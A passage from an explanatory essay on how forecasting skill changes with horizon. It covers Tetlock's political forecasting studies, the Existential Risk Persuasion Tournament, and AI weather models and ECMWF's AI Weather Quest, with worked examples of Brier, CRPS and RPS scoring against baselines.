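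Overlapping windows also reduce the evidence. Fifty years of monthly data contain 541 five-year windows, but neighbouring windows share 59 of their 60 months, and only ten windows fit without overlap. Slow-moving events similarly reduce the evidence for the baseline. In the drought example, 240 months of past data carry about as much information on the base rate as 13 independent months, so the estimated base rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. That error adds about 0.012 to the baseline's expected Brier score, more than the 0.01 gap that a test with 780 questions could detect.

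Skill estimates at neighbouring horizons can also be almost perfectly correlated. In *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability*, Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw examined predictions of stock returns from dividend yields (dividends divided by share prices) and calculated a correlation of 99% between the estimates for one and two years ahead, and 94% between those for one and five years. Even if returns were unpredictable, shared sampling error would make the apparent predictive power grow roughly in proportion to the horizon, as it does in the actual data. For overlapping forecasts, the evaluator should therefore resample whole blocks of consecutive dates, each longer than the longest horizon, and test the curve as a whole before interpreting its slope.

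## Political experts' forecasts over 1 to 25 years

As the horizon grows, forecasts can become less accurate and experts' lead over other people can shrink, but either can happen without the other. If specialists' Brier score rises from 0.10 at one year to 0.20 at ten years, and that of well-informed generalists rises from 0.13 to 0.23, both groups have become much less accurate but the specialists' lead is still 0.03. The common claim that specialists may predict next year's politics a little better than other people, but that everyone is guessing five or ten years out, confuses these two changes.

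Most of the evidence comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has run forecasting tournaments since the mid-1980s. Other records of long-range forecasts are hard to use.

### Why old long-range forecasts are hard to score

Luke Muehlhauser searched for such records for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how much to trust forecasts of ten years or more. He concluded that past forecasting exercises provide very little evidence on this question.

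Many of the forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964, forecasters expected "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" by 2000, which could mean one universal vaccine or wide use of several ordinary ones. Others are precise, but nobody kept the right data. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, so someone who was right half the time may have been badly overconfident or perfectly calibrated. They had little incentive to be accurate, since most exercises had no plan for checking the results. Where one method did better than another, it is hard to know why, because methods were not assigned at random. It is also unclear how far the results apply to the kinds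 of forecast a grant-maker needs.

The biggest problem for measuring skill is the lack of baselines. Anyone can build a good record by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion. To tell easy forecasts from skilful ones, an evaluator needs a simple poll or a trend extrapolation for the same questions, and Muehlhauser found that these were usually unavailable.

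A new study of at least 400 old forecasts, funded by Open Philanthropy, had a further problem because it treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast described the deep-space antennas that would be operating in 1985, and the study marked it as 13 years off because the antennas were already there in 1972. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

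Muehlhauser thought Tetlock's projects came closest to avoiding these problems. Tetlock's questions had precise answer options that covered every possible outcome, the forecasters gave probabilities, and the researchers planned from the start to score the forecasts.

### The Expert Political Judgment study

Tetlock published the main results in the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The forecasters were economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Most had a doctorate, and they averaged 12 years of experience, according to Collins's summary, *Expert Political judgment*. A review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* reports 284 experts and 82,361 predictions, while *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) gives about 28,000 predictions. The two counts would be consistent if the larger one counts probabilities,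 because a typical question had three possible answers and needed a probability for each.

Each expert made forecasts for four countries, two inside their specialism and two outside it, on about seventeen variables. These included whether the ruling party would lose, keep or strengthen its majority, whether economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same, and whether defence spending would rise as a share of the budget. The most common horizons were 1, 3, 5, 10 and 25 years. When the book came out, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had reached their target dates. Its "short-term" results cover one to two years, and its "long-term" results therefore mostly cover three to five.

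Many questions covered the same variable at two horizons, such as inflation over two years and over five. Differences in topic therefore distort the comparison across horizons less than in the hobbyists' records from PredictionBook and Metaculus, where the topics changed with the horizon.

Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with several baselines. The weakest, known as the "dart-throwing chimp", gave every possible answer the same probability, or 33% each if there were three. Stronger rules gave each outcome its usual frequency as a probability or predicted that the recent past would continue. The strongest were generalised autoregressive distributed lag models, which predict a variable from its own earlier values and those of related variables.

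Gardner and Tetlock write that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. The statistical models beat everyone, and Collins, in the review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, says they beat the experts by far more than the simple rules did. In the 2024 follow-up, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report that experts had trouble beating base-rate extrapolation on changes of leader, changes of policy and macroeconomic indicators.

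One reason was that forecasters gave the status quo too little probability. Specialists made this mistake more than people forecasting outside their field, according to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*. Another reason was overconfidence. Events that experts considered 90% likely happened about 70% of the time, Tetlock said in the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*.

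### How much accuracy fell over five years

In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that the accuracy of these experts "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser looked up the figures behind that sentence and found a smaller drop than expected. The first two columns below come from his review. The third is discrimination minus reliability, which equals the lead over the hindsight base rate by Murphy's decomposition.

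| Forecasts | Reliability (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) | Lead over the hindsight base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 0.023 | 0.027 | +0.004 |
| Experts, long-term | 0.026 | 0.021 | −0.005 |
| Non-experts, short-term | 0.024 | 0.023 | −0.001 |
| Non-experts, long-term | 0.020 | 0.021 | +0.001 |

The "non-experts" are mostly experts forecasting outside their own field. By Tetlock's conversion, the experts' discrimination fell only from about 16% of the variation in outcomes to about 13%. But there was little skill to begin with. Everyone in the table scored within half a point, on a 100-point scale, of what the base rate alone would have scored.

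The table weakly supports the common claim about the gap between groups. Experts lead non-experts by 0.005 in the short term and trail them by 0.006 in the long term, but these differences are tiny and come without error bars. LeCompte's review offers an explanation for them. Tetlock divided forecasters into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many sources and doubt themselves more. Hedgehogs did notably badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialism, perhaps because their errors grew as they projected a rigid view further ahead. Foxes did better than hedgehogs at both ranges, and people who did well on short-term questions also tended to do well on long-term ones.

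In Tetlock's next project, the Good Judgment Project, the accuracy gap between top forecasters and regular ones widened with horizon, though the horizons reached only about a year. The project was one of the teams in a large tournament that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2011, and it identified "superforecasters" by their top accuracy in earlier rounds. Just before a question closed, both superforecasters and regular forecasters nearly always leaned towards the right answer. About 375 days out, regular forecasters did no better than chance at telling events from non-events, while superforecasters did substantially better and were roughly as accurate as they were at 125 days. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, said that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as regular forecasters were 80 days ahead. Most of the project's questions ran for only one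 to six months, so the figures for a full year probably rest on far fewer questions.

### The "dart-throwing chimp"

Tetlock is popularly said to have proved that experts forecast no better than a chimp. The British politician Michael Gove cited Tetlock's book during the Brexit campaign as a reason to doubt experts' warnings. Tetlock called this "a somewhat dangerous misreading" in the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*.

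Tetlock and colleagues correct the story on two points. Experts did beat random guessing, and the book had no data bearing directly on whether forecasting is futile beyond three to five years, because the long-range questions hadn't resolved. Experts also beat Berkeley undergraduates, so knowing something about politics did help, but specialist knowledge added little to a good general education. Gardner and Tetlock say that additional knowledge stops helping much at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*.

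Gardner and Tetlock are partly responsible for the misreading. In 2011 they wrote that the average expert was "only a bit better than the proverbial dart-throwing chimpanzee", and in 2015 Tetlock said that it was very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than the chimp when forecasting five years ahead. The average also hides a difference between hedgehogs, who did worse than chance, and foxes, who beat chance and sometimes the extrapolation rules.

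The chimp's random guesses are the wrong baseline for measuring skill because they don't take into account that incumbents usually survive or that most borders stay where they are. Losing to rules that did take such patterns into account was more damaging for the experts.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

Alongside the main study, Tetlock asked small groups of experts for longer forecasts. He and his colleagues scored these in 2022, once the 25-year questions had resolved. They had deliberately picked variables that change slowly, because predicting who will be US president in 25 years is hopeless and such questions would have favoured the sceptics.

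In one set of questions, forecasters estimated how likely each country was to declare itself a nuclear power, after at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Thirteen people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997, of whom four and eleven, respectively, counted as proliferation specialists. Each group considered 21 countries, ranging from Pakistan and Iran to Sweden and Brazil. India and Pakistan held their tests in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Counting countries twice if they appeared in both years, the 25-year frequency was 5 out of 42, or 12%.

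The other set of questions, asked only in 1997, covered 40 possible secessions and border changes, such as a breakaway in Sudan, Quebec leaving Canada or a shift in the border between Russia and Ukraine. Nine of the 34 forecasters were specialists in the subject. Nine of the 40 changes (23%) happened within 25 years.

Tetlock and colleagues used two simple baselines. One always forecast 0%, meaning no change, and the other forecast the hindsight base rate for each horizon. All scores below are Brier scores.

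| Questions | Years ahead | Share that happened | No change | Hindsight base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
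| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Everyone's accuracy falls at longer horizons, but so does the baseline's, because more events happen in 25 years than in five. The proliferation specialists' skill against the hindsight base rate was about 65% at ten years and 52% at 25, while the generalists' was about 30% and 24%. At five years only one event had happened, and the published scores are rounded too coarsely to show whether the specialists had any skill. On borders, both groups' skill was about 33% at five years, 36% at ten and 14% at 25.

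The border forecasts look worse under the logarithmic score. A constant forecast at the 25-year frequency would have scored 0.53, and both groups scored 0.51, which is almost no skill. This is partly because forecasters could choose only multiples of 10%, and 65% of all their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues changed these zeros to 1% before calculating logarithmic scores, so each border change that a forecaster had rounded down to "impossible" brought a large penalty.

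### Whether the specialists' lead shrank

On nuclear weapons, the specialists' lead over the generalists did not shrink at longer horizons. In Brier scores, it was 0.01 at five years and 0.03 at both ten and 25 years. In logarithmic scores, it was 0.04, 0.07 and 0.09 at those three horizons, which was close to 35% of the generalists' score each time.

For countries that went nuclear within 25 years, specialists had given an average probability of 72% and generalists 52%. For countries that didn't, the averages were 9% and 13%. The gap between the two groups of countries was therefore 63 percentage points for specialists and 39 for generalists. At five years the gaps were 55 and 33 points, so the specialists' lead was almost as large.

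Specialists also raised fewer false alarms. When they put the chance of a country acquiring nuclear weapons above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Tetlock and colleagues had predicted the opposite, reasoning that people who study a danger for a living have reason to exaggerate it.

Specialists had no lead over generalists in forecasting border changes. Specialists gave a 37% probability to the changes that happened within 25 years and generalists gave 41%, while both groups gave 14% to those that didn't happen. Generalists also gave higher probabilities to the changes that happened at five and ten years, but the overall difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant.

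Tetlock and colleagues also report that accuracy fell faster on borders, where expertise gave no early advantage, than on nuclear weapons. The Brier score worsened by about 0.005 a year on borders and 0.002 a year on nuclear weapons. The hindsight base rate's score worsened by about 0.004 a year on both topics, so the difference isn't simply because borders changed more often. Forecasters' scores worsened at close to the baseline's rate on borders and at about half that rate on nuclear weapons. But this compares only two topics, and they differ in many other ways. For example, one war can move a border, while building a bomb takes years of engineering that leaves traces.

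The paper's regressions can't show whether specialists' accuracy declines more slowly than generalists' on the same topic. They include one term for time and one for expertise, which forces the estimated decline in accuracy to be the same for both groups.

### How far to trust the 25-year results

The specialists' lead on nuclear weapons has a p-value below 0.001, but the test treats the 42 questions at three horizons as 126 separate observations. A country that tests a bomb in year four counts as a "yes" at five, ten and 25 years. Only ten of the 126 outcomes were "yes", and all ten came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. The effective sample is therefore much smaller than 126, and the specialists' high scores depend heavily on their concern about those three countries, which specialists were known to worry about at the time.

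Sceptics could also fairly object that the skill figures rely on a weak baseline, since the base rate gives Sweden the same chance as North Korea and any newspaper reader could do better. The objection has less force against the comparison with generalists, who read newspapers too. Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether the specialists' lead came from easy cases. The specialists still led when the analysis included only the three countries that went nuclear, when it added Iran, and when it then added Iraq, Syria and Libya. The results for the wider sets are more convincing. The check on the three countries alone is weak evidence because scoring only the events that happened rewards whoever gives the highest probabilities.

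They also recalculated the scores as if events had turned out differently. If Iran had built a nuclear bomb by 2022, the specialists' lead would have been slightly larger. Another question in the 1997 survey was whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists gave this a 5% chance over the next ten years and generalists gave it 13%, so the specialists scored better when no nuclear war came. If one had broken out before 2007, the generalists would have scored better, with a combined Brier score of 0.73 for the ten- and 25-year forecasts, against 0.85 for the specialists.

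Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the study. The samples were small, forecasters judged their own expertise, and the probability scale was too coarse for rare events. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and about 7% of the answers were missing. The questions were chosen to give forecasters a chance to show skill, and the period was fairly calm. Tetlock and colleagues say they were surprised to find anything worth reporting, and that the study's main value is in prompting discussion of better studies.

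Their projections beyond 25 years deserve even less weight. They fitted the curve

Brier score at t years = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/α)^(−β)]

to each group's results, with α and β as fitted constants, and extended it to a century. On borders, both groups reach 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, just after 50 years. On nuclear weapons, both stay below it for the full hundred. But this curve always rises towards 1, the worst possible score. Every forecaster must eventually cross 0.25 under it, while someone who knows nothing and states the base rate never does.

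### Cumulative risk

Long-range questions usually ask whether something will happen at any point before a deadline, so a forecaster has to work out how risk adds up. If the chance in each period is f, and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one event in T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

The term (1 − f) is the chance of getting through one period safely, so (1 − f)^T is the chance of getting through all T periods. In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, a 1% chance of nuclear war each year means a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%, over a century. Adding the yearly risks would give 100%, and averaging them would give 1%.

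To see which method people used, the researchers took each forecaster's 5-year probability and calculated what the formula implied for 10 and 25 years. Someone who said 20% for 5 years should say 36% for 10 years and 67% for 25. The forecasts differed from the formula's results by 8 percentage points on average, and from those of simple addition by 10. Most people who started at 10% or higher raised their forecasts too little as the period lengthened. The proliferation specialists came closest to the formula.

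The forecasts of nuclear war show the same difference. The specialists' average of 5% for ten years compounds to 12% for 25 years, 23% for 50 and 40% for a century, close to their actual averages of 11%, 29% and 40%. The generalists' 13% compounds to 29%, 50% and 75%, but their actual averages were 18%, 30% and 42%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the generalists' inconsistency, because their forecasts varied widely and compounding each one before averaging would give lower figures.

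The same effect can make a baseline inaccurate. Over the first five years, 10% of the borders in the study changed. Compounding that rate predicts that 41% would change within 25 years, but only 23% did. When a group contains a few fragile borders and many stable ones, the fragile ones tend to change early, and those that remain are less likely to change. An evaluator who wants a 25-year base rate should therefore look for past 25-year periods, or compound the risk separately for each type of case, before resorting to one short-run average for the whole group.

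### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute collected a newer set of long-range forecasts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some as far ahead as 2100, and earned rewards for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025, so the current scores cover horizons of about three years or less.

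The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, a gap like that between the 50th and 3rd percentiles.

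Individual participants failed to beat simple rules that predicted no change or extrapolated the current trend, much as in *Expert Political Judgment* two decades earlier. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat "no change" but not the trend. Many of the questions suited simple rules because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly.

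AI was a large exception to the slow pace of change, and both groups underestimated its progress. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
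| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Domain experts were less wrong on all four outcomes, but these all reflect the same surge in language models, so they amount to little more than one observation. Superforecasters were closer on climate technology. They expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while experts expected 0.60 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters were also closer on the price of green hydrogen. Two groups can therefore be equally accurate overall even though each is more accurate on some topics, as with nuclear weapons and borders in Tetlock's data.

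The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Accurate and inaccurate participants held similar views, so knowing who was accurate gives no reason to move the estimates up or down. Accurate forecasters may still be better at long range, but nobody can score those forecasts yet. The same difficulty arose with Tetlock's proliferation specialists. They did better than generalists on nuclear war over 10 and 25 years, but the two groups' forecasts for 50 and 100 years were almost identical.

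The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to then compare the same people's accuracy at short range and at five to eight years, which will test more directly whether a forecaster's lead lasts.

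## AI weather forecasts over days and weeks

Weather forecasters have measured how skill changes with horizon more thoroughly than researchers in any other field, because they get results quickly and have long used climatology and persistence as standard baselines. They issue new forecasts every day and can check a ten-day forecast ten days later, so they can compare accuracy at different horizons within weeks, while researchers who study political forecasts may wait decades.

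The usual physics-based benchmark is IFS-ENS, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs. It solves the equations of the atmosphere 50 times from slightly different starting conditions. The 50 results, called members, form an ensemble that gives probabilities. If 15 members have rain in Paris next Tuesday, the forecast chance of rain is 30%. AI weather models learn how the atmosphere changes over a short step, usually six hours, from about 40 years of past weather instead of solving the equations.

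### Building a skill curve for a weather model

*Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and physics-based ensembles from 112 start times in 2023 and 2024. The AI models started from the global atmospheric state in ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations. A typical model predicts the state six hours later, then uses that prediction as its next input, so it reaches ten days after 40 steps. To produce an ensemble, the model repeats this process with different random noise for each member.

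At each horizon, the evaluator computes the forecast's CRPS at every point on a global grid and averages it over all points and start times, weighting each point by its area. The evaluator does the same for climatology, which here is the full distribution of past weather at that place and time of year. The skill is one minus the ratio of the forecast's average CRPS to climatology's.

In this design, every start time supplies one case at every horizon, for the same variables and places. This avoids the changing mix of topics that distorted the PredictionBook and Metaculus curves. Errors at neighbouring horizons are still strongly correlated, so *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) uses confidence bands that cover the whole curve at once.

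The number of ensemble members also affects the score. For a perfectly calibrated ensemble of N members, the usual CRPS formula gives an expected score 1 + 1/N times that of an infinitely large one, which is 2% worse with 50 members and 10% worse with ten. At long horizons, this can determine whether a model appears to have any skill. If a forecast's true skill is 8%, scoring only ten members gives an expected skill of 1 − 0.92 × 1.1, or about −1%. *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) uses a "fair" version of the CRPS that removes this penalty.

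### Ensemble averages and blurred forecasts

Evaluators can average an ensemble's members into a single map and compute its squared error, or they can score the whole distribution with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Skill scores from the two methods aren't comparable. If errors follow a bell curve and the ensemble's spread σ is correct, the expected squared error of the average is σ² and the expected CRPS is σ/√π. A forecast whose spread is 20% smaller than climatology's therefore has 20% skill by the CRPS but 36% by squared error.

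Squared error also rewards forecasts that don't resemble real weather. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain in one of two valleys and leave the other dry, and nobody can tell which. A forecaster who picks a valley has a half chance of being exactly right and a half chance of being 20 mm wrong in both valleys, so the expected squared error is 200. Forecasting 10 mm in both valleys always gives a squared error of 100. This blurred forecast has half the expected error, even though it describes something that can't happen. Absolute error has a different flaw, because if the storm is equally likely to hit any one of three valleys, forecasting dry weather in all three gives the lowest expected error.

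An AI model trained to minimise squared error will produce the blurred forecast. The blurring increases with the horizon, because more of the detail becomes unpredictable. If a realistic-looking forecast has a correlation of r with the actual weather, shrinking its departures from normal to r times their size minimises its squared error. This is much like the mix of persistence and climatology in the drought example. Without the shrinking, the forecast does worse than climatology once r falls below one half. A blurred model can therefore appear skilful for longer than a sharp one that contains the same information.

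The CRPS removes this incentive because an ensemble can include both possibilities. If half the members put the rain in each valley, the average miss is 10 mm and half the average difference between members is 5 mm, so the score is 10 − 5 = 5 mm. If every member has 10 mm in both valleys, the score is 10 mm, no better than picking a valley at random. Both ensembles average 10 mm in each valley, so the squared error of the average is the same for both.

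The CRPS also has a weakness, because it scores each place separately. An ensemble that put rain in both valleys in a quarter of its members, and in neither valley in another quarter, would also score 5. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) addresses this concern for an AI model trained on the CRPS. It reports that one member of a forecast from January 2018 showed no blurring at 15 days or even at 60, unlike earlier models trained to give single forecasts. One forecast judged by eye is weak evidence, but it is more reassuring that the training also scored patterns at different spatial scales, as Adamov and colleagues note.

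A single forecast can be turned into probabilities using the outcomes that followed similar forecasts, which takes less computing than running an ensemble. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) applied this method to ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast and compared the result with the real ensemble. The converted forecast looked slightly better at one day, partly because the conversion was tuned on the test data, but worse at seven and ten days. It probably fell behind because a real ensemble shows which situations are unusually uncertain, and this matters more at longer horizons.

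### Skill over the first two weeks

AIFS-ENS is ECMWF's AI ensemble. The table shows its CRPS skill against climatology at four horizons, averaged over seven weather variables, in Adamov and colleagues' comparison. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows approximately how much lower the AI ensemble's error was.

| Horizon | AIFS-ENS (AI) | IFS-ENS (physics) | Error reduction from AI |
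|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 70.7% | 65.0% | 16% |
| Second shortest | 58.0% | 51.8% | 13% |
| 10 days | 25.6% | 20.7% | 6% |
| Longest | 8.4% | 8.0% | 0.4% |

By ten days, both systems have lost most of their skill against climatology, and at the longest horizon only about 8% is left. The AI model's lead over the physics-based one also shrinks, from 16% to almost nothing. This suggests that the AI model makes better use of information about the starting conditions, an advantage that fades as chaos erases that information. Schloer and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly two to three weeks.

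The comparison may slightly favour AI, because ERA5 becomes available only after a delay and a forecaster working in real time couldn't have started from it. Any benefit should be greatest at short horizons, where the AI model's lead is largest. At the longest horizon, the gap of 0.004 is probably too small to rank the two systems. Adamov and colleagues treated skill differences of up to about 0.02 as too close to call in tests with only four start times. Using 112 start times reduces the uncertainty, but probably not enough to settle which system is better at that horizon.

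Newer models may have widened the gap for some variables. Google reports that WeatherNext 3, from September 2026, has a Brier score and CRPS for precipitation up to 50% lower than those of physics-based models. That figure is a best case and doesn't specify a forecast horizon. Physics-based models are also weak at precipitation, so even half their error might not be far below climatology's.

Many AI models do worse than AIFS-ENS at long range. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), a review, finds that models built for ordinary weather forecasting often fall below climatology after about ten days. Their forecasts can still contain information by then, because small biases build up over dozens of steps, and a sharp single forecast scores worse than climatology even when its correlation with the weather is almost one half.

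Forecasting skill also lasts longer for large, slow patterns than for the weather at one place and hour. One example is the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical storms that moves slowly eastward around the globe. Schloer and colleagues built AIFS-SUBS, a version of ECMWF's AI model for forecasts up to six weeks ahead. Its predictions of the oscillation's cloud pattern kept a correlation above 0.5 with observations for 33 days, compared with 25 for the physics-based model. They caution that the five test years contained few independent episodes.

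### The AI Weather Quest

ECMWF has run a public competition for forecasts three and four weeks ahead since August 2025. Teams submit forecasts every week, before anyone knows the outcome, so later information can't leak into them.

Teams forecast temperature and precipitation over land, and air pressure everywhere, for days 19–25 and days 26–32. ECMWF's *Evaluation System* defines normal conditions from the previous 20 years. For each place and week, ECMWF collects 100 past values from around the same date and finds the thresholds that divide them into fifths. Teams then give the probability that the forecast week's value will fall in each fifth.

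The scoring uses the ranked probability score (RPS), summed over the boundaries between the fifths. The ranked probability skill score (RPSS) compares the forecasts with climatology:

RPSS = 1 − (total RPS of the forecasts ÷ total RPS of climatology)

Climatology assigns a 20% probability to each quintile. ECMWF computes the totals over all weeks and places in a season, weighted by area, before dividing them.

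For example, suppose a forecaster gives 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% to the five categories from coldest to hottest, and these are the true odds. The forecaster's expected RPS is 0.735 and climatology's is 0.8, so the skill is only about 8%, even though the forecaster is right that a very hot week is three times as likely as a very cold one.

Most scores in the competition are this size or smaller. The table compares ECMWF's physics-based model, the IFS, with an entry called LPM in the December–February season. LPM's developer presented the figures at ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026).

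| Variable | LPM, week 3 | IFS, week 3 | LPM, week 4 | IFS, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 8.9% | 6.2% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| Air pressure | 4.7% | 5.6% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Precipitation | 6.5% | 1.3% | 4.6% | −0.5% |

Some of the temperature skill may come from global warming. The thresholds are based on the past 20 years, so a forecaster can gain a little skill just by predicting somewhat warmer weather everywhere than in that period. The base rate known in advance therefore differs from the one calculated in hindsight, as it does for political questions.

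LPM ranked second at week three and third at week four, although it uses no machine learning. It blends ECMWF's forecasts with a version of them corrected for their average error over recent weeks. Its developer describes it as having "no training, no extra parameters".

#### How many entries beat climatology

To qualify for a season's ranking, a team must submit forecasts from the same model in all 13 weeks. ECMWF's *SON Awards Webinar* (2025) lists 13 eligible teams for September–November 2025. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that five models had positive average skill at both horizons that season. In December–February, seven of 18 eligible teams did, which barely changed the share, from 38% to 39%. ECMWF's newsletter (2026) reports that more teams and models beat climatology over successive seasons of the first year.

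Talib and colleagues took the early increase as a sign that teams were improving their models. But a later analysis in ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) found that much of the growth came from new models, while the number of established models with positive skill stayed fairly stable. Scores were also especially high during an El Niño–Southern Oscillation event, a slow swing in Pacific Ocean temperatures, and during recent heatwaves, so some of the success reflects periods that were easier to predict.

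#### Comparison with ECMWF's own forecasts

MicroDuet, from a team of Microsoft and university researchers, led in both of the first two seasons. Talib and colleagues found that it significantly outperformed the IFS for all three variables at both horizons. According to the team's own page, *AI Weather Quest*, MicroDuet doubles the skill of ECMWF's forecasts even after ECMWF's usual bias correction. But MicroDuet takes those forecasts as input, so the result shows the value of correcting a physics-based model rather than replacing one. The best purely data-driven model, AIFShera, significantly beat the IFS only for precipitation. This was the easiest variable on which to beat the IFS, since in September–November the corrected models of all six forecasting agencies in the competition scored below climatology for precipitation, according to *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*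 (2026).

In the MicroDuet team's tests on 2024 data, one of its two correction methods raised the skill of ECMWF's raw temperature forecasts for week three from −8% to 19%. The raw forecasts evidently contained information about which weeks would be warm or cold, but their probabilities were unreliable. AI models can do very badly outside their intended range. The Kenya-based team Fahamu ran ECMWF's medium-range AI ensemble out to week three, and the ensemble's precipitation error was more than double climatology's in every week with a score. Blurring also remains a problem. A Chinese team reported it in the precipitation forecasts of an entry that combined several AI models, including one trained on the CRPS.

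Climatology alone is thus a lenient baseline for judging whether machine learning helps. Earlier contests used stricter baselines. The Subseasonal Climate Forecast Rodeo, described in *Improving Subseasonal Forecasting in the Western U.S. with Machine Learning* (2018), gave prizes only to entrants who beat both a bias-corrected physics-based model and damped persistence, a mix of recent conditions and climatology. The World Meteorological Organization's 2021 challenge used climatology and a recalibrated ECMWF forecast. In the Quest, a simple correction like LPM's would serve the same purpose.

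The rankings may not be stable yet. ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists CMAandFDU, SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as top scorers for March–May 2026, but only CMAandFDU had been a top scorer in an earlier season's webinar.

### Why political and economic forecasts are harder to test this way

Weather forecasters can test the same kind of forecast many times. In one year they can start a ten-day forecast every day for thousands of places and check almost all of them before the year ends. Even the Quest's baseline for a single week at a single place uses 100 past values. By contrast, twenty years of US history contain five presidential elections, and all the "yes" outcomes in Tetlock's nuclear data came from three countries.

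Past weather is also a good guide to future weather, because the laws of physics don't change and the climate shifts slowly enough for the last 20 years to serve as a baseline. Schloer and colleagues note, however, that warming is a reason to favour recent data for training. By contrast, a new party or a change in central bank policy can make a political or economic base rate obsolete within months. Weather forecasts also have no effect on the weather, whereas predicting a bank run can help cause one because people react to the prediction.

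Weather modellers can also test a new model on old dates. Schloer and colleagues left 2007–2011 out of AIFS-SUBS's training data and then tested the model on those years. They acknowledge that the test isn't perfectly clean, because the training data included the years before and after. Leaving five years out of a language model's training data would be much harder, because people keep writing about events long after they happen.

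Even in weather, evaluators lose some of these advantages as the horizon grows. In the first two weeks, one year supplies many nearly independent cases. Beyond that, much of the skill comes from a few events a year, such as sudden stratospheric warmings, in which the winds high above the pole abruptly weaken or reverse. Only four of these occurred in AIFS-SUBS's five test years. ECMWF began running the model experimentally in real time in late 2026, and its *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) warns that a single year of forecasts isn't enough to assess the model fully. Researchers typically evaluate forecasts at this range over around twenty years, which contain about 174 separate six-week periods, while the same number of separate five-year periods would take 870 years.

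## AI forecasts of numerical series

Many everyday forecasts predict series of numbers, such as electricity demand, road traffic or monthly inflation. Few of these series follow known equations the way the atmosphere does, so forecasters rely mostly on past values. The simplest rules, persistence and the seasonal naive forecast, repeat those values.

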